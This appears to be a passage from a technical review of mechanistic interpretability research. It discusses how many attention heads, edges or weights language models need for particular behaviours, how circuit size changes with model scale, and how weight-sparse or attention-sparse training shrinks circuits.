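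Kervadec and colleagues suggest 0.1 per cent as the smallest scale at which a circuit can be basically faithful, but their result is only an upper bound on the size needed, so smaller faithful circuits may exist. The figure also doesn't apply to circuits for narrow tasks, because studies of those circuits usually count edges between whole components instead of between tokens.

### Which predictions need more of the graph

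To compare inputs, Kervadec and colleagues measure the area between each error curve and zero, and call this area computation density. A larger area means that the model needs more edges for that prediction. They describe the axis for subgraph size as logarithmic, but their printed formula uses plain differences in size, which would give almost all the weight to subgraphs with more than 1 per cent of the edges.

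Density depends partly on the text, since inputs with high density in one model tend to have high density in another. The rank correlation between two models' densities on the same inputs ranges from 0.26 to 0.71, with a mean of 0.52. Density also rises weakly with the full model's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its output. This correlation averages 0.22 and is as low as 0.04 in one model. Part of it may come from the score, because a distribution with nearly all its probability on one token is easy to match once the subgraph predicts that token.

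More frequent words need less of the network, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.45. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* finds the same trend with a causal search. Its circuits in Pythia 410M keep 4.9 per cent of edges for rare tokens and 4.1 per cent for very frequent ones, although the model does the task about equally well for both.

Kervadec and colleagues infer that small subgraphs encode shallow statistics such as word frequency. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, since a small subgraph could be using the context properly on easy sentences. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, give more direct evidence. They trained masks that keep some individual weights and set the rest to zero, in Pythia and GPT-2 models of up to a billion parameters. With 0.17 per cent of its non-embedding weights kept, Pythia 1B made errors that correlated at 0.96 with those of a bigram model,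 which predicts the next word from the current one alone. They then trained other masks to match the full model's output. The sparsest of these agreed more with the bigram model than with the full model.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) also found early guesses followed by later refinement in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* They used a learned translation to read a prediction out of each layer, rather than training subgraphs. In Pythia 6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the first layer's top guesses were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed almost 80 per cent of those early guesses. The first layers alone therefore rarely determine the final prediction, and the fifth of the s-Trace core that lies in the second half of the network may be essential.

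### An earlier estimate that was 300 times higher

Four months earlier, *Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) had concluded nearly the opposite, that language models generally compute densely. It appears to be an earlier version of the same project. Its four authors are all among the May paper's five, long passages are almost identical, and both papers use Wikitext, the same kind of graph and total variation distance. However, the May paper is a separate publication and does not cite the earlier one.

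| | January | May |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 13, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters | 10, with 7 to 14 billion |
| Average input | 20 words | 40 words |
| Edge score | Size of the vector | Size as a share of everything entering the node |
| Growth | All connected edges above a threshold | The best available edge, one at a time |
| Sizes tested | 15 thresholds | 26 fixed sizes |
| Edges for the likeliest token | About 30% (OLMo 2 7B) | About 0.1% |
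| Shape of the curve | Roughly a straight line | A steep fall, then a long tail |

The new edge score probably accounts for much of the difference. Suppose an early update of size 5 enters a node whose inputs total 10, and a late update of size 20 enters one whose inputs total 500. A threshold of 10 on raw size drops the early update and keeps the late one, though the early update is half of its node's input and the late one only 4 per cent. If vectors grow through the layers, as they often do, a raw threshold would leave out the early edges that form the core in May. Neither paper tests the changes one at a time, so this is a guess.

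The results about inputs changed much less. In *Sparse or Dense?*, the correlation between models averaged 0.48, and rarer words again needed denser computation. In three of five models, density also fell as the context grew longer, which Kervadec and colleagues had predicted because later words are easier to guess. But the number of possible attention edges grows with the square of the context length, so the share of edges needed could fall even if the number needed did not.

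Kervadec and colleagues warned in January that a better way of choosing edges might lower their estimate. The May estimate was lower by a factor of about 300, and it could fall further. In both papers, matching the full distribution closely takes far more of the graph than matching only the most likely token.

### How many upstream parts a single neuron needs

In July 2026, Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, asked a more local question: how many earlier parts determine whether one MLP neuron fires? A neuron's input is a sum, to which each upstream part contributes its activation times its alignment, meaning how closely the vector it writes matches the neuron's input weights. They ranked the upstream parts by

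relevance = alignment² × variance of the activation

A part that hardly varies gets a low score because its average can replace it. Knittel and Pfister kept the top-ranked parts and the token embedding, and replaced everything else with averages. They tested Qwen2.5 0.5B and four sizes of GPT-2 on general text.

With 5 per cent of the upstream parts, ranking moments by the reduced input placed a neuron's active moments above its inactive ones more than 90 per cent of the time in most layers. At 10 per cent the match was closer. In the first layer even 1 per cent was enough, because the neurons there respond mainly to the current token. A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small has about 43,000 upstream parts, counting earlier neurons and the entries of each layer's combined attention vector, so 5 per cent is still about 2,150 parts.

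These single-neuron tests use upstream activations from an intact run, as restoration curves do. Knittel and Pfister therefore also applied every neuron's mask at once, in all layers, so that errors could build up. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Removing the least relevant quarter of the connections left perplexity almost unchanged, while removing a random quarter raised it noticeably. The advantage of selecting by relevance over keeping the most variable parts for all neurons began to shrink at 5 to 10 per cent in the two smaller GPT-2 models, at about 15 per cent in the two larger ones, and at 15 to 25 per cent in Qwen.

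Each neuron has its own list of inputs, and a part that one neuron doesn't need may be essential to another. The lists together could therefore cover the whole network, so a tenth of GPT-2 may not be enough for ordinary text. The lists are the same for every sentence, whereas s-Trace picks new edges each time, which is one reason to expect larger shares here.

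## Do larger models need more components or fewer?

In most comparisons, a larger model uses more components than a smaller one for the same behaviour. The share of attention heads it uses stays about the same, but the share of edges falls sharply because the number of possible edges grows much faster than the number of heads. The largest model compared below has 2.8 billion parameters (trained weights), which is small by current standards.

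### Circuits in six Pythia models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text. They covered six sizes, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and four simple tasks: choosing the right name, subject–verb agreement, picking "he" or "she" to match a name, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They ranked the edges with EAP-IG and used a binary search to find the smallest set that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. They counted the heads and MLP blocks in each circuit and averaged the counts over many stages of training.

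Circuits tended to be larger in larger models on all four tasks. The correlation between model size and the number of components was 0.9 for years, 0.72 for both names and agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. With only six models, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so only the correlation for years is significant. The other three are also positive, but they come from the same six models and so add less support than separate experiments would. The result for names is weaker still, because the smallest model never learns that task and so its circuits for it mean little.

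These correlations also do not show whether the share of components in a circuit rises or falls with model size. The six models have 54, 156, 408, 144, 408 and 1,056 heads and MLP blocks, in order of parameter count. The fourth, with 1 billion parameters, has fewer but wider layers than the third. If every circuit contained the same share of its model's components, the correlation between circuit size and model size would be 0.90, so the measured values fit a constant share about as well as a slowly falling one.

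The search also had a limit that may exaggerate the growth. Tigges and colleagues considered only circuits with up to 5 per cent of a model's edges. That is about 180 edges in the smallest model and 80,000 in the largest, counting three inputs per head as Hanna and colleagues do. If a behaviour in the smallest model needs 300 edges, the search can't find a circuit that reaches 80 per cent, and any count it returns will be too low.

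### More edges, but a smaller share

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives edge counts for five of the same models. Its main task is copying: the prompt contains five random words and a sixth, then ten other words, then the first five again, and the model has to produce the sixth. A second task is subject–verb agreement with a distracting noun between the subject and the verb.

The circuits come from ACDC (automated circuit discovery), which goes through the edges and removes each one that changes the output by less than a set threshold when removed. In the table, the edge counts for copying are the published shares multiplied by the total number of edges in the model, and the shares for agreement are the published counts divided by that total.

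| Model | Heads and MLP blocks | Possible edges | Kept for copying | Kept for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 54 | 1,324 | 410 (30.9%) | 30 (2.3%) |
| Pythia 160M | 156 | 11,467 | 1,410 (12.3%) | 99 (0.9%) |
| Pythia 410M | 408 | 80,581 | 3,550 (4.4%) | 133 (0.2%) |
| Pythia 1B | 144 | 10,009 | 910 (9.1%) | 151 (1.5%) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 408 | 80,581 | 2,260 (2.8%) | 386 (0.5%) |

The totals are lower than Hanna and colleagues' method would produce, because this graph gives each head one input instead of three.

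From the smallest of these models to the largest, the number of edges kept for copying rises 5.5-fold. Their share of all edges falls 11-fold because the total number of edges grows 61-fold, roughly with the square of the number of components.

Dividing the kept edges by the number of components removes most of this effect. For copying, the circuits keep between 5.5 and 9 edges per head or MLP block, with no steady trend. For agreement, they keep between 0.3 and 1. So the circuits grow roughly in line with the number of components, and the percentage of edges kept falls mostly because the number of possible edges grows faster.

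However, the copying circuits are less faithful in the larger models. In the runs used to choose the thresholds, the circuit's KL divergence from the full model was 0.24 at 70 million parameters, 0.28 at 160 million, 0.29 at 410 million, 0.48 at 1 billion and 0.50 at 1.4 billion. The larger models' circuits would therefore probably need more edges than the table shows to match their full models as closely as the smallest model's circuit does. The smallest model is also a poor baseline, because it copies correctly only 30 to 67 per cent of the time, depending on how common the words are, while the others succeed at least 92.9 per cent of the time.

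The search method also greatly affects the measured growth. To reach half of the full model's accuracy, EAP-IG needed about 610 edges at 70 million parameters and 11,300 at 1.4 billion, an 18-fold rise, while ACDC's edge count rose 5.5-fold. EAP-IG needed 1.5 times as many edges as ACDC in the smaller model and 5 times as many in the larger one. ACDC remeasures the output after each removal, whereas EAP-IG scores the edges once, and those scores seem to select poorer sets in larger models. Tigges and colleagues also used EAP-IG, so some of the growth they found may come from how EAP-IG ranks edges.

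### The same number of components, but wider ones

A model can also grow by having larger components instead of more of them. Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B have the same number of layers and heads, but the vectors in the larger model are twice as long, which gives each head and MLP block four times as many weights. Pythia 160M and Pythia 1B also have graphs of similar size. Comparing the models within each pair helps separate the effect of more parameters from the effect of more components.

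For copying, the larger model in each pair keeps about 35 per cent fewer edges than the smaller one, but for agreement it keeps 1.5 times as many in one pair and 2.9 times as many in the other.

The drop for copying may come from the pruning thresholds. In both pairs, the search used a threshold one step looser for the larger model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that one step changes circuit size by a factor of two to three, which is more than enough to account for the drop. The thresholds for agreement came from a separate search, so they may have affected the rise as well. It is therefore unclear whether a behaviour needs fewer components when they are wider. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also cautions that five models are too few to separate the effect of model size from the effects of graph shape, task performance and redundancy.

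### Gender bias in four sizes of GPT-2

Vig and colleagues also plotted restoration curves for gender bias in other sizes of GPT-2, including a distilled version, a small model trained to imitate a larger one. The table shows how many heads were enough to match the effect of changing the attention weights of all of them.

| Model | Heads | Enough on Winobias | Enough on Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|
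| GPT-2 distilled | 72 | 6%, or about 4 | 4%, or about 3 |
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 7%, or 10 | 4%, or about 6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 8%, or about 31 | 5%, or about 19 |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 6%, or about 43 | 4%, or about 29 |

The share of heads hardly changes, while the number of heads rises about tenfold. If each head kept the same number of connections, the share of edges would therefore fall.

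The behaviour also changed across these models, though. The average total effect on Winobias is 0.12 in the distilled model, 0.25 in small, 0.77 in medium and 0.75 in large, so the heads in the larger models have a larger effect to reproduce. Vig and colleagues also filtered the test sentences separately for each model by the size of the effect, keeping 61 for the distilled model and 94 for GPT-2 large. Some of the extra heads could be responding to sentences on which the smaller models show no clear bias.

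### Larger GPT-2 models lose more heads before they fail

*Too Big to Fail* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) compares removal curves across model sizes by masking growing shares of the heads in GPT-2 small, medium, large and XL. The aim was to test whether larger models resist damage better, as some researchers believe larger or more efficient brains do in dementia. The study measured perplexity on transcripts of healthy people describing a standard picture used in dementia testing, so the results reflect general next-word prediction rather than one narrow choice.

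They ranked the heads by how much each head's gradients changed while the model trained further on similar transcripts. At each step, they masked equal numbers of heads from the top and bottom of the ranking.

In GPT-2 small, the logarithm of perplexity rose almost linearly with the share of heads masked. In GPT-2 large and XL, it stayed fairly flat until 40 to 50 per cent of the heads were masked, then rose faster and faster. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so 480 to 600 of them, including the 240 to 300 that ranked highest, were masked before its predictions became much worse. When Li and colleagues instead masked columns of the embedding matrix, which holds the vectors for the vocabulary, the four model sizes behaved alike. The larger models' extra resilience therefore seems to lie in their attention heads.

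Half of the masked heads are the ones ranked least important, so these curves are flatter than an ordinary removal curve would be. The ranking is also indirect, since a head's gradients can change a lot in training even if removing the head would do little harm. If the ranking is poor, the high-ranked heads may not have mattered much.

Li and colleagues also used comparisons between each intact model and a copy with some heads masked to distinguish transcripts of people with dementia from those of healthy people. They report that this worked best with 12 of 144 heads masked in GPT-2 small, 92 of 384 in medium, 388 of 720 in large and 1,080 of 1,200 in XL. These counts are much less reliable as measures of resilience, because each is the masking level that happened to score best on a test set of only 48 transcripts, where a single transcript changes the accuracy by two percentage points.

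Although larger models are more resilient in general prediction, some of their behaviours can still be easy to break. When Bair and colleagues removed five of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, which is about five times the size of GPT-2 XL, the model's accuracy on school word problems fell by more than half.

### More copies, narrower roles, or only a larger total?

The counts could change with model size for several reasons, which would produce different curves. Suppose a small model has 100 heads, and a behaviour takes ten sequential steps, with one head for each. A larger model has 1,000 heads. The table shows what an ideal search would find under each explanation.

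| Model | Heads involved | Fewest that keep the whole behaviour | Fewest whose removal destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10 | 10 (10%) | 1 |
| Larger model, same ten heads | 10 | 10 (1%) | 1 |
| Larger model, ten copies for each step, any one of them enough | 100 | 10 (1%) | 10 |
| Larger model, ten copies for each step, each doing a tenth of the work | 100 | 100 (10%) | 10 |
| Larger model, each step split into ten smaller ones | 100 | 100 (10%) | 1 |

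If a larger model has more heads in total but uses the same number for the behaviour, the keep-only curve is unchanged when plotted against the number of heads and looks steeper when plotted against the percentage. Adding interchangeable copies of those heads also leaves the keep-only curve unchanged, but flattens the removal curve. If the copies instead each contribute part of the effect, both curves become more gradual. If the larger model splits the computation into more steps, it needs more heads to reproduce the behaviour, and removing any one of them still breaks it.

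The evidence best fits the explanation that larger models have several copies of a head, each contributing part of the effect. The number of heads in the gender-bias experiment rises with model size, which is hard to explain if the same few heads produce the behaviour at every size or if any one copy is enough. GPT-2 XL's resilience to head removal is hard to explain if every head performs a separate, necessary step, although later heads may also be compensating for the removed ones (self-repair). But these results come from different behaviours and different kinds of curve. Nobody has drawn both keep-only and removal curves for one behaviour across this range of sizes, so the results can be matched to the table only loosely.

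Studies of what the heads do also suggest that larger models repeat roles more than they add new ones. For the name task, Tigges and colleagues found much the same three-step procedure in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters:

1. Early heads detect that a name has occurred before.
2. Their output goes to a second group of heads, which steer later attention away from the repeated name.
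3. A last group copies the remaining name or lowers the score of the repeated one.

At each step, these heads generally accounted for more than half of the possible effect of all the heads that could contribute. Heads that detect duplicate words were missing from the circuit of the 160-million-parameter model but present in others, which is weak evidence of extra roles.

Gender bias shows a similar repetition of roles among heads. On one example sentence, the three strongest heads in GPT-2 small each attend to something different: the stereotypical person, the words after that person, and the other person. In GPT-2 large, two of the three strongest heads attend to the stereotypical person. In Pythia 1.4B, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* identifies 25 heads that attend to the word that followed the same sequence earlier, which is the pattern needed for copying. All 25 are in the part of the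 circuit that every test condition shares.

### Do different inputs use different edges?

Larger models could also divide the work by input, with some components handling common words and others handling rare ones. A mixed set of prompts would then need more components, even if each prompt needed few. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested for this specialisation by drawing the words for the copying task from four frequency bands, plus a mixed condition, and running three searches in each with fresh words.

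At first the circuits appeared to be specialised. In all five models, two circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than two from different bands. Circuits for rarer words were larger in the four larger models. They also did better on common words than circuits for common words did on rare ones, with accuracies of 92.1 and 71.7 per cent in Pythia 1.4B.

To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges that appear in all five conditions, then added the edges found in only one band. In Pythia 1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band the edges came from and by 73.3 points on the other conditions. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by 1 point. Across the five models, the added edges helped 81 to 97 per cent as much on other conditions as on their own.

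In another test, the researchers replaced the model's internal state at the last word with its state from another prompt. In the four larger models, the output then followed the inserted state at least 94 per cent of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band.

These tests can detect specialisation when it exists. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six of these models, separate ablations had confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components, and edges found only for one rule gave no benefit on the other. So the frequency bands in Pythia probably share one mechanism, at least when each edge covers all token positions. Edges still had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points when tested on their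 own band. This advantage disappeared when the replacement values were zeros, but zeros also reduced the larger models' accuracy to almost nothing, leaving little room to see a difference.

Repeated searches find circuits that overlap less in larger models. If we treat two circuits from the same band as equal in size, their overlap implies that they share about 89 per cent of their edges in Pythia 70M and 56 per cent in Pythia 1.4B. Combining the two gives a set 11 per cent larger than either circuit in Pythia 70M and 44 per cent larger in Pythia 1.4B. So the number of edges that can take part in some adequate circuit grows faster with model size than the number in any one circuit.

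This could be because larger models have more alternative routes for the same computation, or because the search becomes less stable when it has more edges to choose from. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats the first explanation, redundancy in the model itself, as plausible but unproven.

Most of the disagreement seems to concern edges rather than components. In Pythia 1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions give only about 12 per cent accuracy on their own. Letting the components at the start of those edges use all their outgoing edges raises accuracy by 85 points, compared with only 22 points in Pythia 70M. Counting components and counting edges can therefore lead to very different conclusions about the same circuit, and the difference is larger in the bigger model.

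### Models above three billion parameters

Tigges and colleagues tested how well Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters do the four tasks, but left them out of the circuit search because of the computation required. One result from a larger model comes from Bhaskar and colleagues, who found Boolean-expression circuits in CodeLlama-13B with at most about 1,550 edges, or roughly one for each of the model's 1,640 heads and MLP blocks. That is similar to the agreement circuits in the larger Pythia models, but the task and the method differ, and one model can't show a trend. The ten models in the s-Trace study by Kervadec and colleagues have similar curves for ordinary text, but the largest is only twice the size of the smallest.

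None of these comparisons includes a frontier model. If the pattern for copying continued, a model with 100 layers of 100 heads would keep between 55,000 and 91,000 edges, which is less than 0.2 per cent of its graph but far too many for a person to study one at a time. That extrapolation goes well beyond the data and assumes a task as simple as copying. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow a wider range of solutions and follow different trends.

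## Can training make a behaviour rest on fewer components?

Elimadi's adversarially trained GPT-2 reached 95 per cent faithfulness with an eighth of the edges that the normally trained copy needed, although both did the task almost perfectly. The smaller circuit was a side effect of training for robustness. Other researchers have trained for sparsity directly, either by holding most weights at zero or by penalising attention between tokens.

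### Transformers with most weights at zero

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI described the first approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix, by absolute size, to zero. A zeroed weight still receives updates, so it can return if it grows large enough. The models start dense, and the share of nonzero weights falls to its target over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many entries.

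To measure circuit size, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. Their components, which they call nodes, are very small: single neurons, single entries of a head's query, key or value vector, and single entries that a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search for a circuit has four steps:

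1. Give every node an on/off switch that applies at all token positions.
2. Freeze the nodes that are off at their average activation over the training text.
3. Adjust all the switches together by gradient descent, to lower the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes that are on.
4. Find the smallest set of nodes that reaches a task loss of 0.15, and count the edges between them.

A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent (e^−0.15) for the right continuation. This is a keep-only test, and replacing the other components with their averages over general text makes it demanding. In one task the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Because both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, patching from the matched prompt would miss the part of the circuit that finds the name. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues got good scores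 more easily with such patching, but found the resulting circuits unsatisfying.

They repeated the search for a range of target losses, and compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicts Python about equally well. At any task loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's, averaged over the tasks. Ablating only the nodes in the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

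Some of that factor of 16 follows from the definition of an edge. Suppose a circuit contains 40 entries of the residual stream and 40 neurons that read from them. In a dense model this makes 1,600 edges, because every weight between them is nonzero. If each neuron had only two nonzero weights among the 40, there would be 80 edges between the same number of nodes. So the sparse model doesn't necessarily use a sixteenth as many neurons, though its circuit still has far fewer connections to trace by hand. A poor search on the dense model is less likely to explain the difference, since Gao and colleagues retuned the search for each combination of model and task, with 256 trial runs each time.

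### Closing a string with nine edges

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The opening tokens are `("` and `('`, and the sparse model's circuit works as follows:

1. In an early MLP block, one neuron is positive for both opening tokens and so marks where a string began. Another is positive for `("` and negative for `('`, and so records the type.
2. A later attention head uses the marker as its key. Its query at the last token is practically constant, so the head attends to the opening quotation mark.
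3. The head copies the type signal to the last token, where its sign favours the matching closing mark.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The two neurons and two attention channels involved have a total of 41 edges to the rest of the network, so even a reader who didn't know the task would have few connections to check.

The circuit for closing nested lists is less tidy, with 283 edges attached to its six channels. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole context, so Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The unpruned model did make these mistakes. Gao and colleagues examined three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

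*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, which is not the case in dense models.

### The cost in capability

When the total number of parameters is fixed, reducing the number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Gao and colleagues improved both by making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. The wider model has more possible positions for those weights and fewer of them per neuron. Circuits in ordinary models tend to grow with model size, but the number of nonzero weights in those models grows too.

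Longer training generally made the circuits larger, even as it improved the model's predictions. So two models with the same architecture and sparsity can have circuits of different sizes because one trained for longer.

Gao and colleagues report that it is still difficult to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar capability. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying full blocks of numbers, so they work inefficiently on weights with scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues conclude that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

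### Penalising attention in an existing model

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid training from scratch. Their method adds a gate to each attention edge, that is, to each pair of tokens that a head can connect. If q is the query of one token and k is the key of another,

probability that the gate is open = sigmoid(q · k)

Ordinary attention can make a weight tiny but not zero, whereas a closed gate cuts the connection completely. The penalty is the expected number of open gates, which is the sum of each gate's probability of being open. Three gates with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would add 1.5 to the penalty.

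Training lowers this number subject to the prediction loss staying at or below a chosen target. When the loss is below the target, the pressure to close gates increases, and when it is above, training prioritises prediction. A further term keeps the model's predictions close to the original's. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, kept 0.44 per cent of its attention edges, while its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29, an increase of about 5 per cent in perplexity. The training therefore preserves the loss only approximately, although the sparse model did about as well as the original on several benchmarks.

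Draye and colleagues then ranked the heads in the original and sparse models by patching each one alone, drew keep-only curves, and found the smallest number of heads that kept 90 per cent of the preference for the right answer. One prompt lists 18 letters and then repeats the list without its last letter, which the model has to supply. The original GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads for this, and the sparse version needed 9. Those nine heads mostly attend to positions a fixed distance back, as one would expect of heads that copy from an earlier list.

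The gap is larger for this prompt than for the main tasks. Those tasks were choosing the right name and completing a later year in GPT-2, and longer name prompts and Python docstrings in OLMo-7B. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads for them, and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges.

The training removed most of the attention edges, leaving about 1 in 450 in GPT-2 and 1 in 230 in OLMo-7B. The number needed for a task fell by a smaller factor, so a task probably uses a larger share of the attention edges in the sparse model than in the original.

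The exact ratios in this comparison are uncertain for two reasons. For each model, Draye and colleagues reported whichever replacement value, zero or the mean, gave the smaller circuits. They also compared the sparse models with the originals rather than with copies trained for equally long without the penalty, so some of the difference between the curves could come from the extra training.

### Ranking for one prompt or for the whole task

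The main curves rank the heads separately for each prompt. Draye and colleagues also averaged each head's score over many prompts and used one ranking for the whole task. The sparse models again needed fewer heads and edges, except on the task of completing a later year with GPT-2, where the sparse model needed more heads than the original.

They suspect that the sparse model uses different circuits for different versions of the task. Suppose it uses four heads on each prompt, with a different four for each of three kinds of year, while the original model always uses the same eight. If heads are ranked separately for each prompt, the sparse model needs four and the original needs eight. A single set for the whole task has to include all three groups of heads, so the sparse model needs twelve and the original still needs eight.

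The per-prompt count is the number of heads one answer depends on, and the per-task count is the number a researcher would have to study to explain the task. Sparse training can lower the per-prompt count while raising the per-task count.

### Does the work move somewhere else?

A count can also fall because other parts of the model have taken over the computation. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, tested this in single-layer transformers. One of their tasks was to add 7 to a three-digit number, digit by digit, with carrying.

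The researchers replaced the usual MLP block with a mixture of experts consisting of four blocks, each a quarter as wide, and a router that sends each token to one of them. The total number of parameters stays about the same, but each token uses only a quarter of the width. After training, they set the output of either the attention or the MLP part to zero and measured the share of digits the model still got right, averaged over five training runs.

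| MLP part | Intact | Attention removed | MLP part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full-width block | 100% | 32.3% | 11.9% |
| One block a quarter as wide | 100% | 19.8% | 23.7% |
| Four experts, learned routing | 100% | 16.8% | 44.3% |
| Four experts, fixed random routing | 100% | 15.8% | 49.1% |

With the full-width block, attention alone does little better than guessing a digit. With four experts it gets 44.3 per cent right, so it has learned to do more of the addition. The narrower width accounts for about 12 of the 32 extra points, and dividing the tokens among several experts accounts for the rest. Dividing them at random has much the same effect as using a learned router. When each token can use two experts instead of one, accuracy without the MLP part falls to 18.7 per cent.

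The shift depends on the task. When the task was addition modulo 113, which attention can't compute alone, removing the MLP part left the model with experts at 7.5 per cent accuracy and the ordinary model at 1.3 per cent. In a counting task, removing it left both near chance. Smithline and Mascioli don't claim that the sizes of these effects carry over to large language models, where computation could also move between layers.

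The finding matters most for sparse attention. Draye and colleagues' curves count only heads and attention edges, but their training also changed the MLP weights. Some of the computation that attention used to do could have moved into the MLP blocks, where the curves would not count it.

The weight-sparse circuits are less exposed to this problem because they include both attention and MLP nodes. Gao and colleagues added a dense table that adjusts the output according to the current token, so that the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow which. But the table can't replace the string circuit, because it has no information about how the string began.

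### What the counts belong to

If two models copy a list equally well but one needs 61 heads and the other needs 9, each number describes how that model implements copying, as far as one search could find, rather than the task itself. The task may require a minimum number of heads in any transformer, but a curve from an ordinary model doesn't measure that minimum. A high count is therefore weak evidence that a task is complicated.

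The same reasoning limits what sparse models can show about ordinary ones. A retrained model may do the task by a different mechanism, and a model trained from scratch does not start with the original's mechanism. The nine edges that close a string would then explain only the sparse model's behaviour.

Draye and colleagues present their method as a way to make models more interpretable, and describe the training as letting a model reorganise its connections. The original mechanism need not survive for that purpose, but they report one sign of continuity between the original and sparse models. They traced how features for "large" raise the score of "small" in the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". Five heads carried 80 per cent of this effect in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original, and the route was consistent with an earlier analysis of such prompts by Kamath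 and colleagues.

Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly. The correlation between their losses on individual tokens is 0.93, almost the same as the 0.94 between two dense models that differ only in their random seed. This is weak evidence that sparse and dense models use similar mechanisms, because some tokens are hard to predict by any method.

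Their other, more direct reply was to train a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. The training rewards accurate predictions even when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other. They then gave the dense model a double-quoted string, shifted the sparse model's quotation-type node towards "single", and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit, to whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

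Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. The edits suggest that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark in a way that corresponds to the sparse model's node. They don't show that the dense model computes or uses this information through as few connections as the sparse model does.

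## If a small set is enough, is the rest of the network unused?

A keep-only curve tests whether a set of components is sufficient, meaning that the behaviour survives when only that set works normally. It doesn't test whether a component is necessary, meaning that the behaviour fails without it, or whether a sufficient set is unique, meaning that no other set of the same size would also be sufficient. Nine heads were enough for the sparse version of GPT-2 to copy a list, but this doesn't show that the model needs those nine, or that the other 135 heads do nothing while it copies.

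### Any one of three, or all three

Suppose a model has 100 components, and only A, B and C affect a behaviour. None of these three depends on another's output. The table compares a model in which any one of them can produce the behaviour alone with a model in which all three are needed.

| | Any one is enough | All three are required |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour recovered by restoring A alone | 100% | 0% |
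| Behaviour lost by removing A alone | 0% | 100% |
| Smallest sufficient sets | A, or B, or C | A, B and C together |
| Fewest to restore for the full behaviour | 1 | 3 |
| Fewest to remove to lose all of it | 3 | 1 |

Ranking components by their single effects can be useless in either model. When any one of A, B and C is enough, removing A has no effect because B and C still work. All three get a removal score of 0, the same as the 97 irrelevant components, so their places in the ranking are arbitrary. In a random order, the first of the three comes 25th on average and the last comes 76th. A restoration curve drawn in that order would reach 100 per cent at about 25 components instead of 1, and a removal curve would stay flat until about 76 components had been removed instead of 3.

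When all three are required, the restoration scores are the uninformative ones. Restoring A alone has no effect, so ranking by restoration again gives a random order, and the restoration curve stays at zero until about 76 components are restored.

Even with a good ranking, a count of 1 on just one of the curves doesn't show whether a single component produces the behaviour or others are also involved. Researchers can tell these cases apart by reporting both counts. The removal count also limits the number of alternative sufficient sets. If removing five components destroys a behaviour, the model has at most five sufficient sets with no component in common, provided that the remaining components don't interfere with one another.

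Interference can make a component look necessary when it isn't. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a small example. For an input x between 0 and 1, three components each output x, and the network computes the first minus the second plus the third, which is x. Removing the first or the third leaves 0, and removing the second leaves 2x, so every component seems necessary. But either the first or the third alone gives the right output. A search that tries to remove one component at a time can't remove any, because only removing two together leaves the output unchanged.

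### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

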